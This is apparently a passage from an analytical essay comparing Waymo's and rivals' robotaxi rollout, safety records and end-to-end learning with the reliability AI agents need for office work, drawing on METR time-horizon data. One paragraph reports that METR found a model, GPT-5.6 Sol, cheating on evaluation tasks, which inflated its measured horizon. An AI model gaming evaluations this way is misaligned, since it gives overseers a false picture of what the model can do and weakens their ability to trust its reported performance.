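| November 2026 | 15 | 4,488 | over 500,000 |

In *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), Waymo expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will almost certainly miss that target, since in mid-November it was still reporting "more than half a million".

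The actual number of weekly rides is probably somewhat higher than 500,000. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million rides in September for all of California, or about 357,000 a week. San Francisco and Los Angeles had roughly 2,100 cars between them, so each car gave about 170 rides a week. If all 3,800 cars were as busy, the total would be around 650,000 a week, which is also FutureSearch's central forecast for the next figure Waymo or its parent company Alphabet will announce. Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, is scaled up from a figure of 1.4 million for the San Francisco Bay Area and looks too high against these state data.

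The expansion is narrower than the number of cities suggests. San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had at least 2,600 of the 3,800 cars in September, so the other 11 cities shared less than a third.

### Are launches getting faster?

Waymo began testing in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2016 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020, more than four years later. This is hard to compare with recent cities because Waymo often drove in a city long before deciding to launch there. For example, it had tested in Miami's rain by 2023 but did not open to public riders there until January 2026. The later stages are easier to compare. The last two columns show Herger's figures for September 2026.

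| City | Driverless rides for employees | First public riders | Open to everyone | Cars | Square miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | March 2022 | – | June 2024 | over 1,200 | over 330 |
| Miami | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | over 200 | 100 |
| Orlando | late 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | over 50 | 60 |
| San Antonio | late 2025 | February 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | over 60 |
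| San Diego | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | July 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | dozens | 50 |
| Denver | July 2026 | September 2026 | – | dozens | 60 |

Waymo took 27 months in San Francisco to go from driverless rides for employees to a service open to everyone. It took five months in Miami, and three each in San Diego and Tampa. Waymo has also learned to launch in several cities at once. It admitted its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on the same day, according to its announcement *Ready to Ride* (2026).

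Some of this speed comes from reusing what the software learned elsewhere. Waymo (2022) predicted that each new territory would go faster, so engineers could concentrate on local difficulties such as snow in New York or human-like mannequins in Los Angeles. Waymo (2023) reports that rain tests in Miami helped it drive without specialists on wet roads in California and Phoenix. By November 2025, Waymo said it was finding fewer local peculiarities with each new city. It gave no numbers, and it had a reason to say this because it was raising money for expansion, but the launch dates are consistent with the claim.

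Waymo also chose its cities, and most of the ones it opened in 2026 have warm weather. It started small in them, with a few dozen cars in some, whereas San Francisco was one of the first places where it had to work out how to run a robotaxi service. The table therefore shows that Waymo can now open a modest service in a familiar kind of city within months, but not how long it would take to build one the size of San Francisco's.

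### Permits, depots and cars

Launch dates also depend on work unrelated to driving skill. Before a company can apply to deploy its cars in California, it must test them with a safety driver and then without one. Each kind of testing must cover 50,000 miles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). A newcomer with 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 25 days for each kind. Waymo's California fleet drives 50,000 miles in three to four hours.

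Approvals can take much longer than the driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* notes that Waymo still needed approval from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in San Diego. The commission gave that approval in mid-August 2026, about two weeks before the first public rides. But the wait may not have delayed the launch much. Waymo started driverless employee rides in Tampa and Denver, where the commission has no authority, at the same time as in San Diego, and opened all three cities to the public on the same day.

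Each city also needs cars and somewhere to charge, clean and repair them. San Antonio and Orlando began driverless rides within weeks of each other, but San Antonio opened to everyone six months after Orlando. Driverless cars had been carrying public riders in both cities since February, so the delay probably had more to do with a shortage of cars, or another operational problem, than with how well the software drove.

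The cost of cars rises with the number of rides, not the number of cities. If we assume a car with its sensors costs $100,000, the 100 cars in Dallas cost $10 million and the 1,200 in San Francisco cost $120 million. According to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. It also reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but the November recall covered little more than half that number.

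More cars don't bring in proportionally more passengers at first. Hubbard found that Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3 percent fewer rides. The cars had no passenger for 47.9 percent of the miles. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or cars may have been getting into position for new areas.

Alphabet's accounts allow only a very rough estimate of the cost per city, because they report Waymo's results within a larger division called Other Bets. That division lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. Waymo grew from five cities to 14 over that year. If the nine new cities caused the entire $620 million increase, each would have cost nearly $70 million a quarter. The real figure is probably much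 lower, because the division has other businesses and Waymo was also enlarging its older fleets, introducing new vehicles and preparing to enter 15 more American cities.

### Freeways, airports, snow and driving on the left

Freeways are the clearest case of a new condition causing trouble. Waymo's cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver when it opened freeway rides to the public. In May 2026 it suspended those rides because of the construction-zone failures that led to the June recall, and it resumed them in late July after updating the software.

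The update didn't solve the problem. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The attempt to pass the Highway Patrol during a traffic break came a day later. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state starting 11 November. The ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

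Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other cities. Its cars run the same driving system everywhere, so a weakness that appears in one city probably exists in the rest, and a good fix would spread just as easily. Adding a city can therefore take much less work than adding a driving condition. Orlando has much the same mixture of junctions, cyclists and parked vans as the cities before it, but a work zone approached at 65 miles an hour is unfamiliar in all of them.

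Airports have taken longer to add than the difficulty of their roads would suggest. In Phoenix in 2022, Waymo started around a train station near the airport instead of at the terminals, first with specialists and employees and later with selected members of the public. In October 2026 it opened service to the airports in San Antonio and Las Vegas. Waymo says riders in Las Vegas get in and out at special zones on the ground level of two terminals. Even if the cars can drive to any airport, Waymo has to agree with each one on where they can stop.

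Waymo's public service has not yet had a real test in snow. Denver opened in September 2026, so its first winter of public service has just begun. Waymo also has no public riders in a country that drives on the left. It has plans for London and Tokyo, but all 15 cities it served at the end of October were in the United States. Engineers could mirror some of their recordings to simulate driving on the left, but the words on road signs would be backwards, and the local rules and habits would still be missing. Toronto drives on the right and wouldn't require a new language, but it has snow and different regulators, and Waymo doesn't expect to carry its first riders there until 2028.

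### Is the service safe in the new cities?

Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, counting all such crashes regardless of fault. That is about 185 crashes instead of roughly 1,026, a difference of 841. The reduction was larger for crashes involving pedestrians, at 93 percent.

These figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, all of which Waymo had opened by mid-2025. They are strong evidence that Waymo can make a city's surface streets safer once it is established there, but they include none of the cities it opened in 2026. A crash count can also miss a serious hazard. The November incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV was concerned for people working on the road.

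California's figures are somewhat reassuring about growth. Companies there must report even the slightest contact. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though the cars drove more miles. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 collisions per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data.

### Cruise and the other operators

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was also expanding into new cities until a single accident stopped it in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, but the software had misjudged the type of collision.

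The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless service everywhere. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it gave up on robotaxis, citing increasing competition and the time and money that growth would take. Waymo has kept most of its business during the freeway ban because regulators removed only one part of its domain and it already had a long safety record on surface streets.

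Waymo's American rivals have expanded more slowly. In March 2026, Tesla's robotaxis operated only in Austin, where a few ran without a human safety monitor, and Amazon's Zoox was running pilots in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla has since expanded to Houston. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Tesla's service area there is about 250 square miles, around five times the area Herger gives for Waymo in the same city. But a company can announce a large service area before it has enough cars to serve it or can remove the human monitors.

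The Chinese operators are closer to Waymo in scale. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, the level Waymo had reached that April. WeRide, another Chinese company, started a driverless service in Abu Dhabi in late 2025, so Waymo isn't the only company whose software can be adapted to a new place.

### Moving a model into a new firm

An AI company that brings a trained model into a new firm can also reuse some work and has to redo the rest. A model that can match invoices to orders in one accounts department should need little new training to do so in another. But someone still has to connect it to the firm's software, get permission for it to see the records, and learn the firm's own rules, such as which manager must approve refunds above $5,000. These jobs resemble the mapping and permits a robotaxi company needs in a new city, and better generalization shortens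 them less than it shortens training.

Suppose the first firm costs $500,000, of which $450,000 goes on training that later firms can partly reuse and $50,000 on local set-up. If the training cost halves with each new firm and the set-up cost stays the same, the *n*-th firm costs

$50,000 + $450,000 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

The tenth firm costs about $51,000. A thousand firms cost $50.9 million in total, of which $50 million is local set-up. Once a model generalizes this well, making it generalize even better saves almost nothing, so the AI company should concentrate on making set-up cheaper. The company has one large advantage over Waymo, because another copy of a model needs computing power but no car, depot or parking space.

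The formula applies only to firms with similar work. Taking the model from accounts into contract negotiation is more like taking a robotaxi onto the freeway, and the training cost could jump back towards its original level. A lab could measure this by counting the kinds of failure at each new firm that required new training tasks. Waymo's claim about local peculiarities is in effect that this number falls from city to city. If it fell from firm to firm within an occupation but rose again with every new occupation, the total cost would depend mainly on how many occupations differ from each other as much as freeways differ from streets.

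A lab could copy the launch sequence too. The model could first prepare payments for a clerk to approve, then make small ones alone, and take on larger ones once its record justified it. It would also need to detect when it had left its domain and stop, as the York guidance requires of a car. Otherwise, a change in the tax rules could lead it to make the same mistake in a thousand accounts departments at once.

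## Did end-to-end learning shorten driving's long tail?

Learning has shortened the list of situations that engineers must handle one by one, but developers still have to deliberately collect examples of rare ones. Tesla and Waymo have moved from hand-written driving code towards large neural networks, and Wayve built its system around one from the start. Waymo, which has by far the longest driverless record, has also kept lidar, detailed maps and a separate safety check.

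### A worker waves traffic through a red light

Suppose a road worker waves cars through a red light. A modular driving system handles this in separately built steps. The perception module turns the sensor data into a list of objects, including a person standing still and a traffic light showing red. The prediction module estimates where everything will be in a few seconds. The list has no field for gestures, so the planning module gets no information about the wave and applies the rule that cars stop at red lights.

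Engineers can fix this by training a gesture detector, adding a field for its output and writing a rule for when a gesture overrides a light. They will then need an exception for a pedestrian waving to a friend. XCON's engineers did much the same work for unusual computer orders.

An end-to-end system learns the whole job from recordings of people driving. The network takes in camera images and outputs a path. The training software compares this path with the one the human driver took and adjusts every layer of the network to reduce the difference. Nobody has to decide beforehand that a detail such as the position of a person's arms matters.

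An end-to-end network still needs examples of rare situations. Suppose that in 10 of 10,000 recordings of red lights, a worker waves the driver through. In the modular system's object lists, those ten look like any other red light with a person nearby, so more recordings wouldn't help its planner. An end-to-end network can learn the difference because the images show the worker's arms. But a network that always stops is wrong in only 0.1 percent of the recordings, so learning the exception would barely reduce its error. If the developer adds another 1,000 recordings of waving workers, always stopping is wrong in about 9 percent of the full set, and learning the exception would reduce the error much more.

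Mistakes are also harder to trace in an end-to-end network. If the car stops despite being waved on, engineers have no gesture field to inspect and may not be able to tell whether the network failed to detect the wave or gave it too little weight.

The two designs can be combined. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not a structure. A system can have separate modules that pass each other learned strings of numbers instead of fixed fields, and training can adjust all the modules together.

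### What the new systems replaced and what they kept

Tesla made the most abrupt change. Version 12 of its driver-assistance software, released in 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets with a single network, according to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*. Tesla made the same change for motorway driving that September. Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, had no such code to replace.

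Waymo gradually moved away from using separate programs to detect pedestrians, track cars and detect when a light had turned green. It now calls that design "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale.

Waymo's researchers tried something close to a pure end-to-end design. *EMMA* (2024) describes a research model, built on Google's Gemini, that took camera images and output the car's path, nearby objects and the road layout as text. The model matched or beat specialised models on several benchmarks, but it was poor at spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power, so it wasn't ready for commercial cars.

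The foundation model that Waymo described in December 2025 has three main parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly and precisely. The second, trained using Gemini, is slower and interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead, it can signal that the car should turn around even if the lanes are physically clear. The third uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. During training, corrections pass back from the third part to the other two. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

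The separate program that checks each planned path must also interpret the scene to some extent, because a simple ban on driving through red lights would stop the car from going when the worker waves it through. Waymo describes this program as AI-based, with hard limits. Waymo's detailed maps show what is normally there, so the car can use more of its computing power on what has changed.

Tesla relies on cameras alone, and Wayve doesn't use detailed maps. Wayve's diagram of its system still includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI couldn't find details of how it works. Understanding AI's writer suspects that each company exaggerates how different its design is.

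### Wayve in unfamiliar cities

If learning generalizes well, a driving system should work in places where it has never trained. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that one model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining or detailed maps. Wayve's test fleet had never driven autonomously in 62 percent of the cities. But Wayve had some data from partners for many of the cities, and it lacked any data for only 14 percent, or about 13.

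People supervised all of the roughly 10,000 hours of driving, and Wayve doesn't say how often they had to step in. The car could have completed the tour even if it had needed help every mile. By February 2026 the tour had covered more than 500 cities. The announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that Wayve didn't fine-tune the model for each city. The training data came from more than 70 countries, so the model could still have trained on recordings from some of those cities.

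Wayve's move to the United States is better evidence of generalization. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the company's model approached its British level of performance after training on 500 hours of American driving data, which one car driving day and night would collect in about three weeks. Most of what the model had learned in Britain must therefore have carried over, even though Americans drive on the other side of the road.

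But the British level was not good enough for driverless service. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that when the two companies began offering rides there in September 2026, a licensed driver still sat behind the wheel, and the city had approved at most 15 cars for a one-year trial. A Wayve executive told City AM's *Wayve* that London has 20 times as much changing construction as San Francisco and 10 times as many vulnerable road users. If so, London is a hard place to start, but the American result still shows only that Wayve can reproduce a supervised level of skill with little new data, not how much data it would take to remove the supervisor.

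### How driving improves with scale

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much Waymo's models improve with more data and computing power. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles, to train 84 models with 900,000 to 118 million weights. Each model received five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

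For the best model at each computing budget, the prediction error *L* followed

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞,

where *C* is the computing used for training, *a* and *b* are fitted constants and *L*∞ is a level below which the error doesn't fall. Since *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as computing grows. The best model size grew as *C* to the power 0.63 and the best number of training examples as *C* to the power 0.44. With ten times the computing, a developer should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and 2.8 times as many examples.

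The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of compute, and needed much more data for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because much of the driving data is uneventful, such as going straight ahead, and teaches a model little.

The researchers also tested how well the models drove, not just how well they predicted recorded traffic, in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affect what happens next. Each test lasted 30 seconds. Ten times a second, the software sampled 128 possible paths and chose one near the middle of the group to follow, with some preference for making progress. A model failed if it caused a collision or if the distance it covered was much longer or shorter than the human driver's. The number of failures fell as training compute grew, along a curve of the same shape.

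This is good news for learned driving, because earlier studies had often found that better prediction didn't lead to better driving. But the amount of computing varied by little more than a factor of 100, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too narrow a range to establish a law for closed-loop driving. Even if the curve holds, progress could require far more computing. If failures fell in proportion to computing to the power −0.25, an exponent chosen only for illustration, each halving would take 16 times as much. Failures also appear to approach a floor, which the researchers think may come from limited data, overlapping examples and overly simple inputs. If so, a better set-up could lower it.

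The simple inputs matter a great deal for the long tail because the models received each road user's position, speed, direction and size, but no images. The inputs would have shown the waving worker as a box without arms, so none of the 84 models could have learned to obey the wave, however much data they had.

An average over many scenes can also hide what happens in rare ones. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) broke down a learned planner's results by manoeuvre. Results for most manoeuvres improved fairly steadily with more data, but those for reversing varied widely because there were so few cases. The planner had no collisions while reversing once it had trained on more than 5,000 scenes, which is encouraging but weak evidence from so few tests.

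Baniodeh and colleagues also found that models trained only on the movements of other road users could predict the Waymo car's movements reasonably well. Ten miles of observing another vehicle were as useful for training as two to three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. Since every car passes many others, this greatly increases the supply of data. All the observations came from Waymo's own sensors, though, so it is unclear how well ordinary dashcam recordings would work.

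### Comparing the results

The companies' records are hard to compare because each company counts different things. Tesla owners have volunteered data on how often they take over from the driver-assistance software. Fortune (2025) reports that the distance between critical interventions on city streets rose from 21 miles to 40 with a newer version. Both versions used end-to-end learning on city streets, so the increase is evidence that a learned system kept improving, but it doesn't show that the system outperformed the hand-written code.

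Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of the software, and some have had no safety monitor on board since January 2026. By the end of September, the cars without monitors had driven nearly 2 million miles. At one critical intervention every 40 miles, drivers would have felt the need to take over about 50,000 times in that distance. The cars had 24 reported crashes. The software had improved by then, Tesla chose where the cars drove, and many interventions prevent something less serious than a crash, but these figures don't show how much each factor contributed to the difference.

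The table's Tesla crash count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's tally of reports to the American road-safety agency NHTSA. The Waymo crash rate comes from Hubbard's California figures.

| Company | Driverless miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million through June 2026 | 6.0 per million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, including the slightest contact |
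| Tesla | nearly 2 million through September 2026 | 24, or about 12 per million miles, under federal reporting rules |
| Wayve | none reported | no rate published |

Different reporting rules may partly explain why Tesla's rate looks twice as high as Waymo's. California and the federal government require companies to report different crashes, and the federal rules changed in June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so federal reports from before and after the change aren't fully comparable either. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have filed more than 2,700 federal crash reports since 2021. Dividing that by Waymo's roughly 300 million driverless miles gives about nine reports per million miles, much closer to Tesla's rate. This is only a rough check, since some of the reports are from Zoox and some may concern supervised driving.

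Injury crashes would be a fairer measure, but Tesla hasn't driven far enough for a useful comparison. At Waymo's rate, 2 million miles would produce only one or two injury crashes. Motorhead mentions at least one driverless Tesla crash that put someone in hospital.

Tesla and its critics both claim more than the numbers support. In July, Tesla's AI chief reported "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 driverless miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By Motorhead's count, Tesla had already reported about three driverless crashes a month since May, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, but the published mileage suggests the opposite for the driverless cars. They had nine crashes in something over 380,000 miles by the end of July, then 15 in about 1.5 million miles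 over the next two months. The crash rate therefore fell by roughly half, although this estimate rests on few crashes.

More recent totals don't settle the question. On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, but the company didn't say whether this includes supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Tesla's new two-seat robotaxi had eight crashes in about two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), but we can't calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

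Remote help also complicates the comparison. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. The reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no crash with a remote driver. Waymo's remote staff advise the car instead of steering it. A learned system can avoid a crash in a rare situation by getting stuck and waiting for a person, and mileage totals include this as driverless driving.

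### What learning has and hasn't replaced

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of end-to-end learning. Waymo has lidar, radar, detailed maps and many more years of driverless experience, while most Tesla robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where the rules are less strict. Waymo's system is also trained end to end. A fair test would put two driving systems in identical cars on the same roads, with the same data and remote help, and vary only the design.

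Waymo says it has tried pure end-to-end systems, but its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that they couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The argument for separate parts is that a developer must be able to show that a car is safe, and engineers can test whether one part finds every pedestrian without understanding the whole network. A collision also can't be fixed by trying again, as a chatbot's bad answer might be. Axios gives no figures to support Waymo's position and notes that stricter standards would favour the company over its newer rivals.

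Tesla's best argument is that good driving depends on judgments nobody can fully write down, such as how far to cross the centre line to give a cyclist room. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, writes that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult" and that learning them from data is easier. He also argues that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. The example of the waving worker supports his argument, since the one fact that mattered was lost at a fixed boundary between modules. Wayve adds that a system without detailed maps or local engineering should be much cheaper to take to new places.

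A system that learns from human drivers can also learn their bad habits. NHTSA is reviewing a petition that claims Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The claim is unproven, but if it is true, one possible cause is that the cars learned to speed from human drivers, and a written speed rule would be a simple remedy.

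Waymo's experience with hand signals is the most direct test of whether general knowledge covers driving's rare situations. In August 2026, Waymo said the Gemini-trained part of its system helps the car interpret signals such as a police officer's hand gestures. Yet it issued the November recall partly because its cars had failed to stay stopped for such signals. The public reports don't explain the failure. The system may have failed to recognise the signals from a moving car, even if it had learned what they mean. Or its language-based part may have responded too late, since Waymo says that part is too slow to control the car directly. In either case, knowledge from outside driving didn't make practice with hand signals unnecessary.

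The developers' methods suggest the same. According to Merritt's (2025) summary of a talk by Elluswamy, Tesla's customers' cars can supply 500 years of driving data every day. That is about ten times as much as Waymo used in its whole scaling study. Tesla still uses software triggers to pick out rare situations, much as Waymo uses its Critic to find poor driving. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues, which also found large gains from including more long-tail scenes in the training data.

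Self-driving therefore supports the idea that learning beats hand-written rules, since all three companies chose learning and Wayve's system adapted from British to American roads with 500 hours of new data. It gives much less support to the idea that a model trained on enough ordinary cases will handle the rare ones unaided. Engineers no longer have to write a response to each exception, but they still have to find the exceptions that the network gets wrong. Tesla and Waymo can search for them in millions of miles of real driving, while a lab that builds office environments has to get its exceptions from specialists or from customers willing to share their data.

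## Does office work need the reliability that driving needs?

Much office work doesn't need the reliability that driving needs, because someone can check a draft or undo a mistake before it does any harm. A model can therefore be useful in an office long before its developer has found every exception. But an agent that pays suppliers or changes security settings can do irreversible damage, and it may work faster than anyone can check.

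### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is very unimpressed by demonstrations. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he recalled riding around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. Waymo took another six years to open driverless rides to the public.

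Karpathy explains such delays as a "march of nines". A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99 percent of the time has two. He says each nine takes about the same amount of work, so a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first of many steps. His team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

This is a rule of thumb, and it is more optimistic than the coverage formulas for the long tail, in which each extra nine of reliability can require 100 times as many scenarios. Each nine can take the same effort only if the system generalizes better as it improves, or if engineers get better at finding and fixing its failures.

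Karpathy thought production software needed many nines of reliability too, because one mistake could leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He made an exception for "vibe coding", letting a model write casual programs. Patel raised the common objection that nobody holds a coding agent to the standard of a human driver, who makes a serious mistake only about once in seven years. But agents produce code constantly, so rare mistakes happen sooner. If an agent makes one catastrophic mistake in seven years of work, a company that runs 2,500 copies around the clock will have about one a day.

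In that interview, Karpathy said agents couldn't yet replace an employee or intern and expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. His own work changed within weeks of the interview. *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026) reports that by December 2025 he was delegating 80 percent of his coding to agents, and that in March 2026 he said he had probably not typed a line of code since. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him saying things had "changed fundamentally" that December.

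He still draws on his driving experience, but now mainly to contrast digital work with physical work. According to a summary of the March *No Priors* podcast, he expects digital work to change first and robots to lag far behind. He had already told Patel that "bits" were a million times easier than the physical world. His new way of coding doesn't refute the march of nines, because an agent can write nearly all of someone's code before it is reliable enough to work alone. He still directs the agents and thinks people can't outsource their understanding of the work.

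### How errors add up

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 100-step task succeeds 37 percent of the time when each step is 99 percent reliable, 90 percent of the time at 99.9 percent, and 99 percent of the time at 99.99 percent.

This assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Suppose instead that each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and that a check catches a share *c* of the errors, after which the agent redoes the step. The probability that a step ends in an uncaught error is then

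*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

The top of the fraction is the chance of an uncaught error in one attempt, and the bottom allows for the repeated attempts. With *e* at 1 percent, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | Uncaught errors per step | 100-step tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, catching and redoing nine in ten of its errors raises its reliability to about 99.9%, and it has to redo only about one step in a hundred. Software tests can catch errors this way in code. A self-driving car can also correct some errors, such as a poor position in its lane, but it can't undo a collision.

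The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and they aren't. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50 percent. Ten attempts and a perfect check would raise that to 99.9 percent if failures were independent, but only to about 67 percent with GPT-5's pattern, because more attempts don't help with tasks the model lacks the skill to do. A model may also miss its own mistakes when it checks its work. If it doesn't recognize that typing dates as text is an error, it will probably approve them.

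The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when errors are concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 90 percent of tasks but gets a tenth of the steps wrong in the others. Its average error rate per step is still 1 percent, yet it completes 90 percent of 100-step tasks, not the 37 percent that the simple calculation predicts. If a company can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail, it can give those to people.

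### How reliable agents are on long tasks

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it completes with a given probability, where length is the time a task takes a human. The figures below come from METR's data, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
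| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

These estimates are rough, and the 50 percent figure for Mythos Preview could be from 8.5 to 55 hours. Still, the 80 percent horizon is consistently four to ten times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, it would be only about three times shorter. The wider gap suggests that models fail some fairly short tasks for reasons mostly unrelated to length.

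Both horizons have grown at similar rates, doubling roughly every 129 days. If that continues, a model's 80 percent horizon should reach today's 50 percent horizon in about 8 to 14 months. That is fast compared with progress in self-driving, but going from 50 to 80 percent reliability is less than half of one of Karpathy's nines.

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview would give a 99 percent horizon of about three and a half minutes. That estimate could be far off, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes.

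Newer models are harder to measure, partly because some cheat. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. Metavert reports that the model's 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR's tasks also have complete instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. OpenAI has measured its agents on tasks its own researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks they completed without help rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also varied by type of work. According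 to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to estimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, far below the hours in METR's table. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, but the gap is large enough that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to what a company can let agents do unsupervised.

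### How much review agents need

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software.

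Agents this unreliable would be useless as drivers, but OpenAI's researchers value them highly. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

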